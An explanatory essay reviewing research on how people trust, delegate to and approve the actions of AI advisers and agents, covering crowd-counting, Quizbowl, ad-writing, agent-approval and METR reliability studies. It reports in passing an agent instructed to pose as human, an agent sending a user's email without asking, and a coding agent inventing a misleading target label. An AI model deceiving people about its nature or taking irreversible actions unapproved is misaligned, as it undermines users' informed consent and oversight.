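People who knew exactly what machines are good at might also follow them on counting and ignore them on pictures. But none of these experiments tested a machine. In Logg and colleagues' studies, the "algorithm" was an average of people's guesses. For the crowd photos, the advice was the published count or double that number, and in the dot study, it was the true number changed by 15 percent.

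The dot study is the clearest example of a label misleading people. Although the AI and the human were equally accurate, 121 of the 156 participants thought the AI was more accurate, and only 21 thought the human was. Most of those who chose the AI explained that machines are good at analysis. This was a reasonable guess, since they had no better evidence, but it was wrong in this case.

Jackson Lu, a co-author of the meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they perceive it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Both conditions depend on what people believe, so people who wrongly believe that a program counts well will still prefer it.

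It's easy to overestimate a program that counts people in photos, because counting sounds like arithmetic. The program must first recognize each person, even those in shadow or half hidden behind an umbrella. If the program is typically off by 30 percent and the average of many people's guesses is off by 10 percent, someone who follows the program because it is a computer will typically be off by three times as much as if she had used the average. In the University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, Aaron Schecter, one of the crowd-counting researchers, says people expect computers to be good at counting. He says they also think loan decisions suit an algorithm because these involve numbers such as income, even though they require judgment.

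People need a record of a machine's performance on the same kind of task to justify following it. For example, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, cite a study in which an AI tool correctly predicted 75 percent of National Football League results, compared with 63 percent for a team of eight sportscasters. That is a good reason to prefer the tool to those sportscasters for predicting football games, but not for estimating the size of a crowd.

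People can also favor an algorithm and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues explained that the human advice came from one person and that the algorithm's was based on the estimates of 314 people. They argue that the ideal weights were 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm, since a participant's own guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314 others. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person (0.34 compared with 0.24), but fell further short of its ideal weight (by 0.66 compared with 0.26).

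### Advice from newer AI

Nobody seems to have repeated the crowd-counting experiments with a language model as the adviser. The closest recent experiment is by Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. They asked 69 people to make forecasts for a city, gave them numerical advice and let them revise their answers. The advice supposedly came from a personal AI assistant, an employer's AI system or a human expert. In rounds with advice from both AI systems, participants gave some weight to each system's advice and roughly a third to their own first forecast. This result compares AI advice with participants' own judgment, so it can't show whether people prefer AI advice to human advice.

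In some rounds, participants had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice. Some didn't try, and others tried but failed. Weight of advice measures only how people use advice they have received, so an experiment that shows participants the machine's estimate may overstate how much people would rely on it at work.

When people receive advice from humans and AI together, the preference for the machine can disappear. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reports two studies in which people used humans and AI equally as sources of information. When the advisers were equally reliable, human advice had more influence overall, but this difference disappeared in the second study, where the advisers' accuracy varied. The researchers suggest that people may favor humans less when they have explicit information about each source's accuracy.

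People may prefer a language model's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. They preferred the model's advice, but the three groups' final donation decisions did not differ. Deciding how much to give also differs from counting a crowd because it has no correct answer.

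## A trivia tournament and an advertising study: what people hand to AI teammates

Two studies recorded whether people keep work away from AI teammates when they can, as some ratings of distrust suggest they would. In a trivia tournament, expert players often silenced an AI that could answer without their approval, but they accepted most of the correct answers it gave them to review. In an advertising experiment, people let an AI partner write more than half of the text. However, nobody in either study had much to lose if the AI did badly.

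### Choosing AI teammates by their results

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held two Quizbowl tournaments, one in person and one online, for *AI, Take the Wheel*. Quizbowl is an academic trivia competition. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, played 24 games. Each team also picked two AI agents from a pool of 16, which entrants in an open competition had built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best agents answered about 80 percent of the tournament's questions correctly and the worst about 30 percent.

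The teams took turns picking agents, and in most rounds the lowest-scoring team went first. Players knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and at first had no record of their performance, so they had to learn how capable each agent was by watching it play. Their picks are better evidence of perceived capability than the ratings people gave artificial teammates in earlier experiments, because a team that misjudged an agent had to play with it.

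The order in which teams picked the agents roughly matched how many points the agents earned. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the correlation was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online. The online result was not statistically significant, since each tournament had only eight agents. Players seem to have judged the agents by results. But every team had to take two agents, so the picks can't show whether players undervalued agents in general.

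### Letting an AI answer without review

The tournament had two kinds of question, tossups and bonuses. In a tossup, a moderator reads out clues that get easier, and the first player to buzz in must answer immediately. A correct answer earns 10 points and a bonus question. A wrong answer loses 5 points if the moderator hasn't finished reading, and it shuts the team out of the tossup and the bonus. The agents could buzz in too, and their teammates couldn't check an answer before it counted, so leaving an agent active meant delegating to it.

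A team could stop delegating to an agent by muting it between questions, which kept it from buzzing for the rest of the game. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat. An agent buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" and reported 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's teammates immediately asked to mute it.

An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted agents up to 30 percent more on topics where agents did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history, where they did well. A general belief that machines are good at calculation and bad at culture doesn't seem to explain this pattern, since spatial reasoning sounds more like a machine's strength than literature does. But all the questions had factual answers, so the tournament can't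 show how players would treat a subjective task.

A team that muted an agent didn't necessarily undervalue it. The agents got 29.4 percent of their buzzes wrong, and the human players got 20 percent wrong. With 10 points for a correct answer and a 5-point penalty for a wrong one, an agent's buzz was worth about 5.6 points on average and a human's about 7, ignoring bonus questions. An agent that buzzes first also takes the question away from its human teammates. So a team could gain by muting an agent that was right 70 percent of the time, if its players would usually have answered before their opponents did.

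Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active throughout. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and lost points that its agents would have earned. Overall, the teams got 79 percent of the extra points that perfectly timed muting would have brought. These figures are estimates because nobody knows whether a human would have answered correctly if an agent hadn't buzzed first with a wrong answer.

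Teams muted an agent too late in 73 percent of cases and too early in 18 percent. Late muting was hard to avoid because the researchers compared teams with a strategy that knows every future answer, while a real team has to see an agent fail first. The early mutes came 9.8 questions too soon on average, almost half of a 20-question game. They may reflect Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people quickly lose confidence in a machine once they see it make a mistake.

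Gor and colleagues also report that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, but this doesn't fit their other figures. If 18 percent of mutes were 9.8 questions early and all the others were on time, the average would be only 1.8 questions early. Including the late mutes should move that average closer to zero or make it late. So it's unclear whether teams were too patient with their agents overall or too quick to give up on them.

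### Accepting an answer after review

A team that won a tossup received a bonus question with three parts, each worth 10 points. For each part, the human players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw an answer from each of their two agents, with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Muted agents still answered bonus questions, so a team could stop an agent from buzzing and still use its answers.

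The players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, a randomly chosen agent's answers 59.4 percent, and the final answers 81.7 percent. Always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have reached only 77.6 percent. The players did better than that partly because they rarely gave up a correct answer of their own and sometimes used the agents' suggestions to work out an answer that nobody had proposed.

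Whether players accepted an agent's answer depended heavily on how sure they were of their own. About half the time, they had no first answer or weren't confident in it, and in those cases they adopted an agent's answer 96.3 percent of the time.

Teams also considered whether the two agents agreed. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. When a team had a real choice between answers, it followed an answer both agents gave in 55 percent of cases. In most of the others, players used their own knowledge to decide which answer to believe, and they were right 90.9 percent of the time. They rarely relied on the agents' confidence scores, and when they did, they were right only 54.5 percent of the time.

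Teams that followed a shared answer were right every time, but this overstates how reliable agreement was. The researchers left out cases where neither the players nor the agents had the correct answer, which are the cases where agents can agree on a wrong one.

Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, but neither feature was a good sign that the answer was right. A better sign was whether the explanation showed that the agent understood the question, as rated by GPT-4o, but players paid little attention to this. When an explanation cited specific clues as evidence, the answer was more likely to be right and players were more likely to be persuaded.

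Players got better at choosing between agents. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27.1 percent of the time early in the tournament and 75 percent later. The rounds had different themes, so easier questions could explain part of the improvement.

Since the same teams muted agents on tossups and adopted their answers on bonuses, players may care a lot about seeing an answer before it counts. That would fit the results of *Assistant or Actor?*, where students gave their highest trust rating to a task in which the agent only made a recommendation. But tossups and bonuses differed in other ways too. Teams lost points for wrong answers only on tossups, and players had more time to think about a bonus. Each agent also used a separate program for each kind of question. One agent used GPT-4o for tossups and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for bonuses, so players who trusted an agent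 differently in the two phases may have noticed a real difference in its ability.

### The score and the value of a question

Gor and colleagues didn't test whether players delegated differently under score pressure or on more valuable questions. Every correct tossup and bonus part earned 10 points, so players never had to decide whether to let an agent answer an unusually valuable question. They also don't report whether teams muted agents more often when they were behind or in the knockout games at the end.

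The researchers released their data, so anyone could check the effect of the score. To test the effect of a question's value, an organizer could announce before some tossups that they are worth 30 points, with a 15-point penalty for a wrong answer. Both the gain and the loss would triple, so the best decision would stay the same. If teams muted the same agents more often on those questions, this would be evidence from behavior, rather than ratings, that people trust an agent less on critical tasks.

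### What the 3.9 and 1.7 percent refer to

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to get help from an agent and that agents misled them 1.7 percent of the time. A conference version of the study gives 3.7 and 1.5 percent. Both versions describe the same tournaments, so they count as one piece of evidence. None of these percentages is a share of all decisions.

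The 3.9 percent is a share of 998 cases in which the players' first answer was wrong or missing. The researchers counted a missed opportunity when the right answer appeared somewhere in an agent's output but the team kept its first answer, which happened about 39 times. The count excludes teams that switched to a different wrong answer, even if the right answer was on the screen.

| Situation | Cases | Share missed |
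|---|---|---|
| All cases | 998 | 3.9% |
| Players were confident in their answer | 178 | 16.9% |
| Players were unsure or had no answer | 820 | 1.1% |
| An agent gave the same wrong answer as the players | 31 | 64.5% |
| Neither agent agreed with the players | 967 | 2.0% |

The average is low mainly because players were unsure in 820 of the cases and had little reason to refuse help. When they were confident, they rejected the agents' help about one time in six. About half of the misses came from 31 cases in which one agent repeated the players' mistake. The players could reasonably take that as confirmation, since they didn't know which agent was right.

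The 998 cases probably include many in which no agent could have helped. The players' first answer was right in 42.8 percent of decisions, and a human or an AI had the right answer in 81.2 percent. So an agent had the right answer when the players didn't in about 38 percent of decisions, or roughly 550 of the 1,440 recorded. If all 39 misses came from those 550 decisions, teams missed about 7 percent of their opportunities. The true figure could be lower if the right answer often appeared only in an agent's explanation.

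The 1.7 percent has a similar problem, because it includes cases in which neither agent gave a wrong answer. The players' first answer was right in 666 cases, and agents misled them in about 11. The two agents agreed with each other in 421 of the 666 cases, and at least one agent agreed with the players in 604. These groups must overlap in at least 359 cases, in which both agents gave the players' correct answer. An agent could therefore have misled the players in at most 307 cases, and did so in about 4 percent of them.

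All of these corrections are approximate because the researchers' figures are inconsistent. A first answer can't be both right and wrong, yet 998 and 666 total 1,664, more than the 1,440 recorded decisions. On either set of figures, teams rejected correct help somewhat more often than they accepted wrong answers, and did neither very often.

### Working with an AI partner on advertisements

Trivia experts know their subject well enough to catch many of an agent's mistakes. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) by contrast studied ordinary people doing a task with no right answer. In October 2024, they recruited 2,234 Americans online to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned each participant to work with either another participant or an agent built on GPT-4o. In the final sample, 976 people had a human partner and 1,258 had the agent.

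The partners had 40 minutes to make as many good ads as they could in a shared workspace, where they could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. The agent could do the same, but only the participant could submit an ad. Everyone earned $9, and the best participants could win $100 prizes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, and they told the agent to pretend to be human. But 94.5 percent of the participants paired with the agent realized that it was an AI.

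In Ju and Aral's study, the agent wrote 58 percent of the text on average, compared with 50 percent for a human partner. The human figure has to be 50 percent because two partners' shares of a text always average half. Participants who had the agent made 73 percent fewer edits to the text themselves and sent 56 percent more messages, shifting some of their effort from writing to telling their partner what to write.

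Ju and Aral call this share of the text "delegation", although participants could review and change everything before they submitted an ad. The researchers had told the agent to ask for confirmation before each action, which probably explains some of the extra messages. The agent's larger share may not reflect trust, because a program that produces a whole paragraph at once will write more than a person who types, even if its partner doesn't particularly trust it.

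Some evidence suggests that people gave the agent more to do because they liked its work. The agent's share of the text was 6.6 percentage points higher in the three minutes after a participant first praised its work than in the three minutes before. There was no such increase for human partners after praise. But people may have praised the agent just before asking it for more, so the increase doesn't prove that a better opinion of the agent caused the change.

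Knowing that their partner was an AI didn't seem to make people give it less work. Participants paired with the agent let it write 59.5 percent of the text if they recognized it as an AI and 52.6 percent if they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, as only 56 people failed to recognize the agent. Still, if the tendency to rate supposed AI teammates lower in the word game also made people keep work for themselves, we would expect those who recognized the agent to let it write less.

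### Better text, worse images and similar results

The researchers measured partners' shares of the work only for text, so they don't know how much of the image work people left to the agent. Participants who had the agent made about 6.6 more image edits each than those with a human partner. They also made 50 percent more ads, so they probably didn't edit images more often per ad. But they made far fewer text edits, even with the additional ads. Ju and Aral suggest that people may have trusted the agent less with images than with text, though they didn't ask participants about this.

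If participants did keep more of the image work, they had some reason to. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales, scoring the text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher than the text from human teams, and the images 0.14 points lower. Within the human-AI teams, ads in which the agent had written more of the text also had higher text ratings, but not significantly higher image ratings. These results apply to GPT-4o and an image generator from 2024. Newer models may be better at images, so we can't infer from these ratings which work people should keep for themselves now.

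Each person who worked with the agent submitted 5.8 ads on average, compared with 3.9 for each person in a human team. But the two people in a human team made 7.6 together. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so the results can't show how many of the extra ads per person were due to the agent. Human-AI teams also wrote ads that were more alike, which could be a drawback for a company that wants varied ideas.

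To see how the ads performed, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of them on the social network X for 20 days in January and February 2025. People saw the ads 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from human-AI teams and human teams did about equally well. Clicks on ads from human-AI teams cost about 12 cents more on average, but with an average click costing $7.53, a difference that small could easily be chance. How often people clicked and how long they read the report also didn't differ significantly.

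An ad whose text scored one point higher had about 3.5 percent more clicks. Human-AI teams' advantage in text was only about a third of a point, which Ju and Aral estimate was worth about 1 percent more clicks. People clicked on about 140 of every 100,000 ads they saw, so that is one or two extra clicks. Better images may have made clicks slightly cheaper, but the evidence is weak.

Writing an ad depends on taste and a sense of what will appeal to people, like the subjective tasks that Castelo and colleagues' participants preferred to leave to humans. Ju and Aral's participants still let an AI do most of the writing. People may therefore be more willing to use an AI for subjective work than their ratings suggest, at least when they can change what it produces. However, the participants didn't choose their partner, and the experiment had no objective task for comparison. They might have let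 the agent do even more if the job had been to calculate an advertising budget.

### Fast and slow feedback

Trivia players learned within seconds whether an agent was right, so they could adjust their trust after every question. Their choice of agents and their growing skill at choosing between answers suggest that they did. Ju and Aral's participants could only judge the agent by how its writing looked to them, because the ads ran three months after they had finished.

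How well an ad is written is a poor guide to how it will perform, since an extra point of text quality brought only 3.5 percent more clicks. An agent that wrote smooth copy nobody clicked on could have kept writing for the full 40 minutes, whereas the agent that answered "Willy Wonka" lost its right to buzz after one question. Participants' trust may have matched the quality of the writing but not the success of the ads. A researcher could test this by showing some teams how the agent's earlier ads had performed and measuring whether they let it write more or less.

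Subjective tasks can also give fast feedback. A comedian finds out at once whether a joke works, while an engineer's calculation of how long a bridge will last may go unchecked for decades. If people let AI do more of the work when they can see its results quickly, they could appear to trust it more on objective tasks only because many of those tasks are quicker to check.

### When little can go wrong

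Neither study varied how much harm an error would do. The winning trivia team received a $150 gift card, and a wrong answer hurt nobody. A weak ad wasted a few dollars of the advertising budget. Ju and Aral warn that their findings may apply less to decisions where errors are serious and irreversible, and Gor and colleagues say theirs may not hold in medical diagnosis or legal review.

When an error has minor consequences, people may use an AI without trusting it much. Suppose a participant expects half of the agent's headlines to be bad. If it takes her five seconds to delete a bad one and two minutes to write her own, she should still let the agent try. She could behave very differently if a bad headline might injure someone and she might fail to notice it.

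Leaving an agent free to buzz was the closest either study came to a high-stakes decision, because nobody could take back a wrong answer. People were also most willing to exclude the AI here, although they may have been reacting to its mistakes more than to the lack of a second chance. Whether people want to approve irreversible actions is a separate question from how much work they will let an agent do.

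Researchers could use Ju and Aral's workspace to study stakes directly. Participants could work with an agent to write a leaflet that tells patients how to take a blood thinner. Researchers would tell half of the teams that a pharmacist will correct the leaflet before patients see it, and tell the other half that patients will receive it as written. The task and the agent would be the same, but an error the team missed would do much more harm in the second group. If the second group let the agent write less than the first group did, the higher stakes would be the likely reason. If they let it write just as much but checked its work more carefully, they would be responding to the stakes without giving up the agent's help.

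## General-purpose agents: which actions people want to approve first

General-purpose agents are AI programs that can read files, browse the web, send messages and make payments for their users. Some of their actions can't be undone, whereas a trivia player who lets the wrong agent answer loses only five points. People who try general-purpose agents seem content to leave them much of the work, but they want to approve certain actions first. It's less clear that they notice problems with an action when asked to approve it.

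### One email among five tasks

*Assistant or Actor?* studied 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech as they used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent that could take such a wide range of actions. After each of five tasks, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including how well it had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. They gave their highest trust rating to a recommendation.

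| Task | Stakes, as the researchers saw them | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

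Students wanted to approve the email significantly more than any other task, and they trusted the agent significantly less with it than with any other task except the schedule. When students described what had seemed confusing or risky about the email, all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

The researchers call this "delegation regret". They argue that the students regretted an action they wouldn't have authorized, even though the agent had carried it out competently. But the task was to have the agent write and send the email, and one student admitted telling it to. That student still thought the agent should have stopped for a review, in case there was context to add or remove. This has little to do with the agent's ability, because even an agent that writes perfect emails may lack context the student has, such as an apology made to the professor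 in person that morning.

Students may also have trusted the agent less partly because they thought it had done a worse job on the email, which they gave the lowest success rating of the five tasks. Or they may have rated it lower because they were annoyed that the agent had sent it. The ratings don't show which came first.

After the session, 14 of the 20 participants considered the agent more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 considered it riskier. Their caution therefore doesn't seem to reflect a low opinion of its ability.

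### When nobody can undo a mistake

The internship comparison also had moderate stakes, but students could ignore a recommendation they disagreed with, whereas they couldn't take back an email the professor had already received.

Suppose the agent gets one schedule in ten and one email in ten wrong. If a student spots each schedule mistake and fixes it in five minutes, she spends an average of half a minute per schedule on corrections. She would gain little by checking each schedule before the agent saves it, because she can check it just as well afterward. But she can prevent the harm from a bad email only by checking it before the agent sends it. She may therefore want to approve only the emails, even if she thinks the agent is equally good at both tasks and expects a mistake in either to matter equally.

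Students were least interested in approving the file check first, even though it had the highest stakes of the five tasks. High stakes alone therefore don't seem to make people want to approve first. The researchers classed the task as irreversible because a student can't take back a submitted assignment, but the agent only said which file was the final version, and the student would still have handed it in. The study has no task in which the agent itself did something both irreversible and very serious, such as submitting the assignment.

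The email was harder to reverse than the other tasks, but another person would also see it, a professor whose opinion matters to a student. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. A follow-up study could try by delaying the same email for an hour and letting the student cancel it in that time. If the wish to approve the email first fell sharply, reversibility would be the likely reason. If it stayed high, students may not want an agent to speak for them.

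Some students also objected to an action that was easy to reverse. In the schedule task, the agent saved a file without mentioning it, and 8 of the 20 said this surprised them. Yet the wish to approve first averaged only 2.55 for that task. For an action as harmless as saving an extra file, the agent may only need to report what it has done.

All the students did the tasks in the same order, so the email was the first time they saw the agent contact anyone. They also knew it went to a test account. The researchers expect stronger objections to a real email, which seems likely. But the high rating is partly a reaction to one version of one agent, which sent messages without a preview. An agent that showed the draft first might have received an ordinary trust score.

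### Whether taking part improves the result

People may want to approve an agent's actions without being good at it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. The agent first wrote a numbered plan for an everyday task, then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks and earned a 5-pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

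| Task | Perceived risk | Agent's plan | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | High | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repaying a credit card | High | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | High | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | Low | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Booking flights | Low | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
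| Planning a trip to Japan | Low | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Averaged over the six tasks, participants ended up with a correct result 54 percent of the time with no involvement and 56 percent with involvement in both stages, a difference that could easily be chance. Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange, where the agent had put two transactions into one step but could carry out only one action per step. It made results worse for the alarms, because some people spoiled a correct plan. Checking the actions helped with the trip, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, but more than three quarters of the participants who could correct its choice still ended up with a wrong result.

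He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. All four groups were calibrated about half the time. Someone who trusted all six plans without reading them would also have scored 50 percent, because three were flawed. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, between 79 and 97 percent trusted each flawed one, depending on the task and the group.

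After seeing the actions carried out, participants judged the outcome correctly about 65 percent of the time. Again, editing plans or checking actions made no significant difference to their accuracy, but participants who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and those who checked actions were less confident in the execution.

These results probably make people look more gullible than they are. The flaw in the currency plan was that it broke the study's own formatting rule, which participants had learned in a short tutorial. Someone who understands money well could read that plan and find nothing wrong with it. A person checking an email to her professor has an easier job because she knows what she wants to say and can compare the draft with that.

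The experiment also can't show how risk affects trust, because all three high-risk tasks came with flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks with correct ones. People who perceived more risk in a task trusted its plan somewhat less, with a correlation of −0.29, but they may have been reacting to the risk, the plan or both. The risk labels came from a pilot study with nine people, and no real money was involved.

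### The activities people keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) examines which activities people would hand over to an AI at all. The researchers surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, more than half of whom used a language model every day. Each person considered nine activities from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of each activity they would want an AI to do if it were able to do the whole thing, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

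People were most willing to hand over travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37). They were least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support (1.51), which included keeping a journal and finding ways to cope with stress. People wanted the AI to do nothing in 32 percent of answers in that area, compared with 10 percent for travel. Creative work, physical health and professional tasks all averaged just under 2.

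Participants also rated how much they would trust an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both to complete each activity. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 3.02 for the agent, 3.41 for the human and 3.43 for the team. Participants trusted the team about as much as the human alone and clearly more than the agent alone. Trust in the agent was lowest for mental health, at 2.49.

The communication activities in the survey included drafting messages, translating and summarizing, which don't commit the user to anything. This may explain why the enthusiasm for automated communication seems to contradict the students' reaction to the email. Scheduling appointments, another of the survey's communication activities, does commit the user, and one participant wanted the AI to find suitable times but ask before confirming any of them.

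Wheeler and colleagues asked every survey participant who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. Only 8.8 percent of the usable answers included an explicit request to review, approve or make the final decision, while 48 percent included a request for the AI to carry out the task. People may not think to ask to approve an agent's actions until it has acted without their approval. The students using OpenClaw had just watched an agent send an email, whereas the survey participants had only imagined an agent.

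To find out why people kept some activities for themselves, the researchers tested which of their other answers predicted how much automation they wanted. With the other factors held constant, people who trusted the agent one point more wanted about 0.47 points more automation, and people who worried one point more that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted 0.08 points less. Concern about privacy made no significant difference, and neither did how much the results affected the person's long-term well-being or identity, or the well-being of people they cared about.

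If the results are taken at face value, doubts about the agent explain most of people's reluctance, loss of meaning explains a little and risk explains nothing. The conclusion about risk is the least secure. Someone might trust an agent less with their medication because a mistake could kill them. Their reluctance would then count as low trust in the model, and the consequences would seem irrelevant. The questions about well-being also don't measure the harm of an error. For example, learning a language may matter a great deal to someone's identity even though getting a verb wrong harms nobody. Participants who wanted little or no automation could choose the seriousness of a mistake as a reason, but the researchers don't report how many did.

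The trust rating also reflects more than perceived capability. The question about automation already asked people to suppose that the AI could do the whole task, so some of those who were reluctant may have doubted its motives, or whether it would do the task well. Since people answered both questions in one sitting, those who liked the idea of handing over a task may also have reported more trust to be consistent.

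Loss of meaning had a small effect on average, perhaps because most of the 45 activities, such as tracking a delayed suitcase, give most people little fulfillment. But people write journals to work out what they feel, and an agent can't do that for them, however well it writes. Someone who prefers to write her own journal is therefore not undervaluing the agent.

### People who trust an agent and people who leave it alone

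What people say about delegation may not match what they do. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes on a data science task with a coding agent. Beforehand, participants rated how involved they usually stay when they work with AI, from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (full human involvement). The researchers then rated each session on the same scale.

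The 12 participants with less expertise in data science were on average about one point less involved than they had said they would be, and none was more involved. The eight experts came close to their ratings on average, with some above and some below. One designer who had described his approach as human-led sent the agent just two prompts, mostly text copied from the instructions. The ratings referred to people's usual work, so he may have described that accurately and behaved differently on a task he didn't know how to do.

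How much work people delegated to the agent did not always match how much they trusted it. The designer who was least comfortable with delegating still handed the analysis to the agent because she couldn't do it herself, and she said that this made her uncomfortable. A data scientist with high trust worked closely with the agent because the data was new to him. A company that judged their trust by how much work each of them gave the agent would have wrongly concluded that the designer trusted it more.

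Participants who trusted AI more were also more confident in what they produced, with a correlation of 0.68, but their work was neither more complete nor more valid. Some of the extra confidence may have come from knowledge, since experts tended to trust AI more. The correlation is also a rough estimate because it comes from 20 people. Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

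The task contained a trap because participants had to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data didn't record who had left. The agent usually invented a substitute label from other information, then used the same information to predict it. For example, if a program labels everyone who sends few emails as likely to leave, it can "predict" this label almost perfectly by counting emails, but the result doesn't show who actually leaves. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 produced one with this flaw. None of those 11, four of whom were experts, noticed it.

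An approval button would not have helped these participants, because they would presumably have approved the finished analysis in front of them, which was around 90 percent accurate. Participants who stayed more involved understood their work better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of it in the time they had (−0.59). People may have to do much of the work they wanted to delegate before they know enough to approve an analysis.

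### Doing a task once and doing it every time

Even people who know that an agent is very capable have good reason to approve some of its actions first, because an agent that can do a task may still fail at it often. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how wide the gap between ability and reliability can be. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that agents can complete, based on how long a human expert, not the agent, needs. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed four times in five.

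METR estimates these horizons by running a model about eight times on each task and fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. In May 2026, METR put the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its 80 percent horizon was only a little over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondhand report. So the model could complete some tasks that take an expert two working days, but tasks had to be less than a fifth as long for it to succeed 80 percent of the time.

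If the two horizons were exactly 16 and 3 hours, the curve for a task that takes an expert *t* hours would be roughly

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/16)^0.83)

On this curve, the agent would complete about 91 percent of one-hour tasks and would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take an expert about four minutes. The four-minute figure lies far from the two points that define the curve, so it illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises but doesn't measure how this model performs on short tasks.

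The horizons are uncertain. METR gave only a lower bound because it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, but doesn't regard those figures as robust. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks, the results changed somewhat, though most stayed within the earlier margins of error. These estimates all concern software tasks, so an agent could be more or less reliable at booking flights.

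People who try out an agent can easily miss this gap. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of getting its first three tasks right, and one that succeeds 99 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance. Someone who has watched three successes therefore can't confidently tell which one she has. If she gives the weaker agent ten more tasks, it will fail about two of them on average and has only an 11 percent chance of completing them all. Rewriting two failed drafts takes her an hour, but two payments to the wrong account could cost her a month's rent.

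The horizons don't show how often people would fail at the same tasks. As with the serious decisions discussed earlier, they are therefore a reason to check the agent, but not to give the task to a person instead. How much a check helps depends on whether the person can spot the error. A wrong account number is easy to catch if the person has the right one in front of her, but even experts had trouble catching the flaw in the employee model.

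*Assistant or Actor?* recommends letting users set permissions by type of action, so that an agent always asks before sending an email, for instance, but never before searching a folder. The researchers warn that people faced with a long list of settings may give up and allow everything or nothing. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to arrange a trip, and only two, paying for the flight and writing to the host, are hard to undo. At 15 seconds each, approving those two would take the traveler half a minute. Approving all 40 would take ten minutes, and she might well stop reading after the first dozen.

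## Professionals who overrule risk scores and diagnostic systems

Someone who approves an agent's payment risks her own money, but when a child-welfare worker, a judge or a radiologist overrules a machine, a mistake may harm someone else. That harm is real, whereas the German students only imagined it. Professionals often overrule machines. Hotline workers in one American county tended to do so when the machine was wrong, while most bail judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm they overruled. Whether overruling helps seems to depend largely on whether the person has useful information that the machine lacks.

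### A fault in a child-welfare score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The worker who takes a call decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a computer program has searched the county's records on the family and given most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely the county is to later remove a child from the home or receive another call about the child. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the program labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

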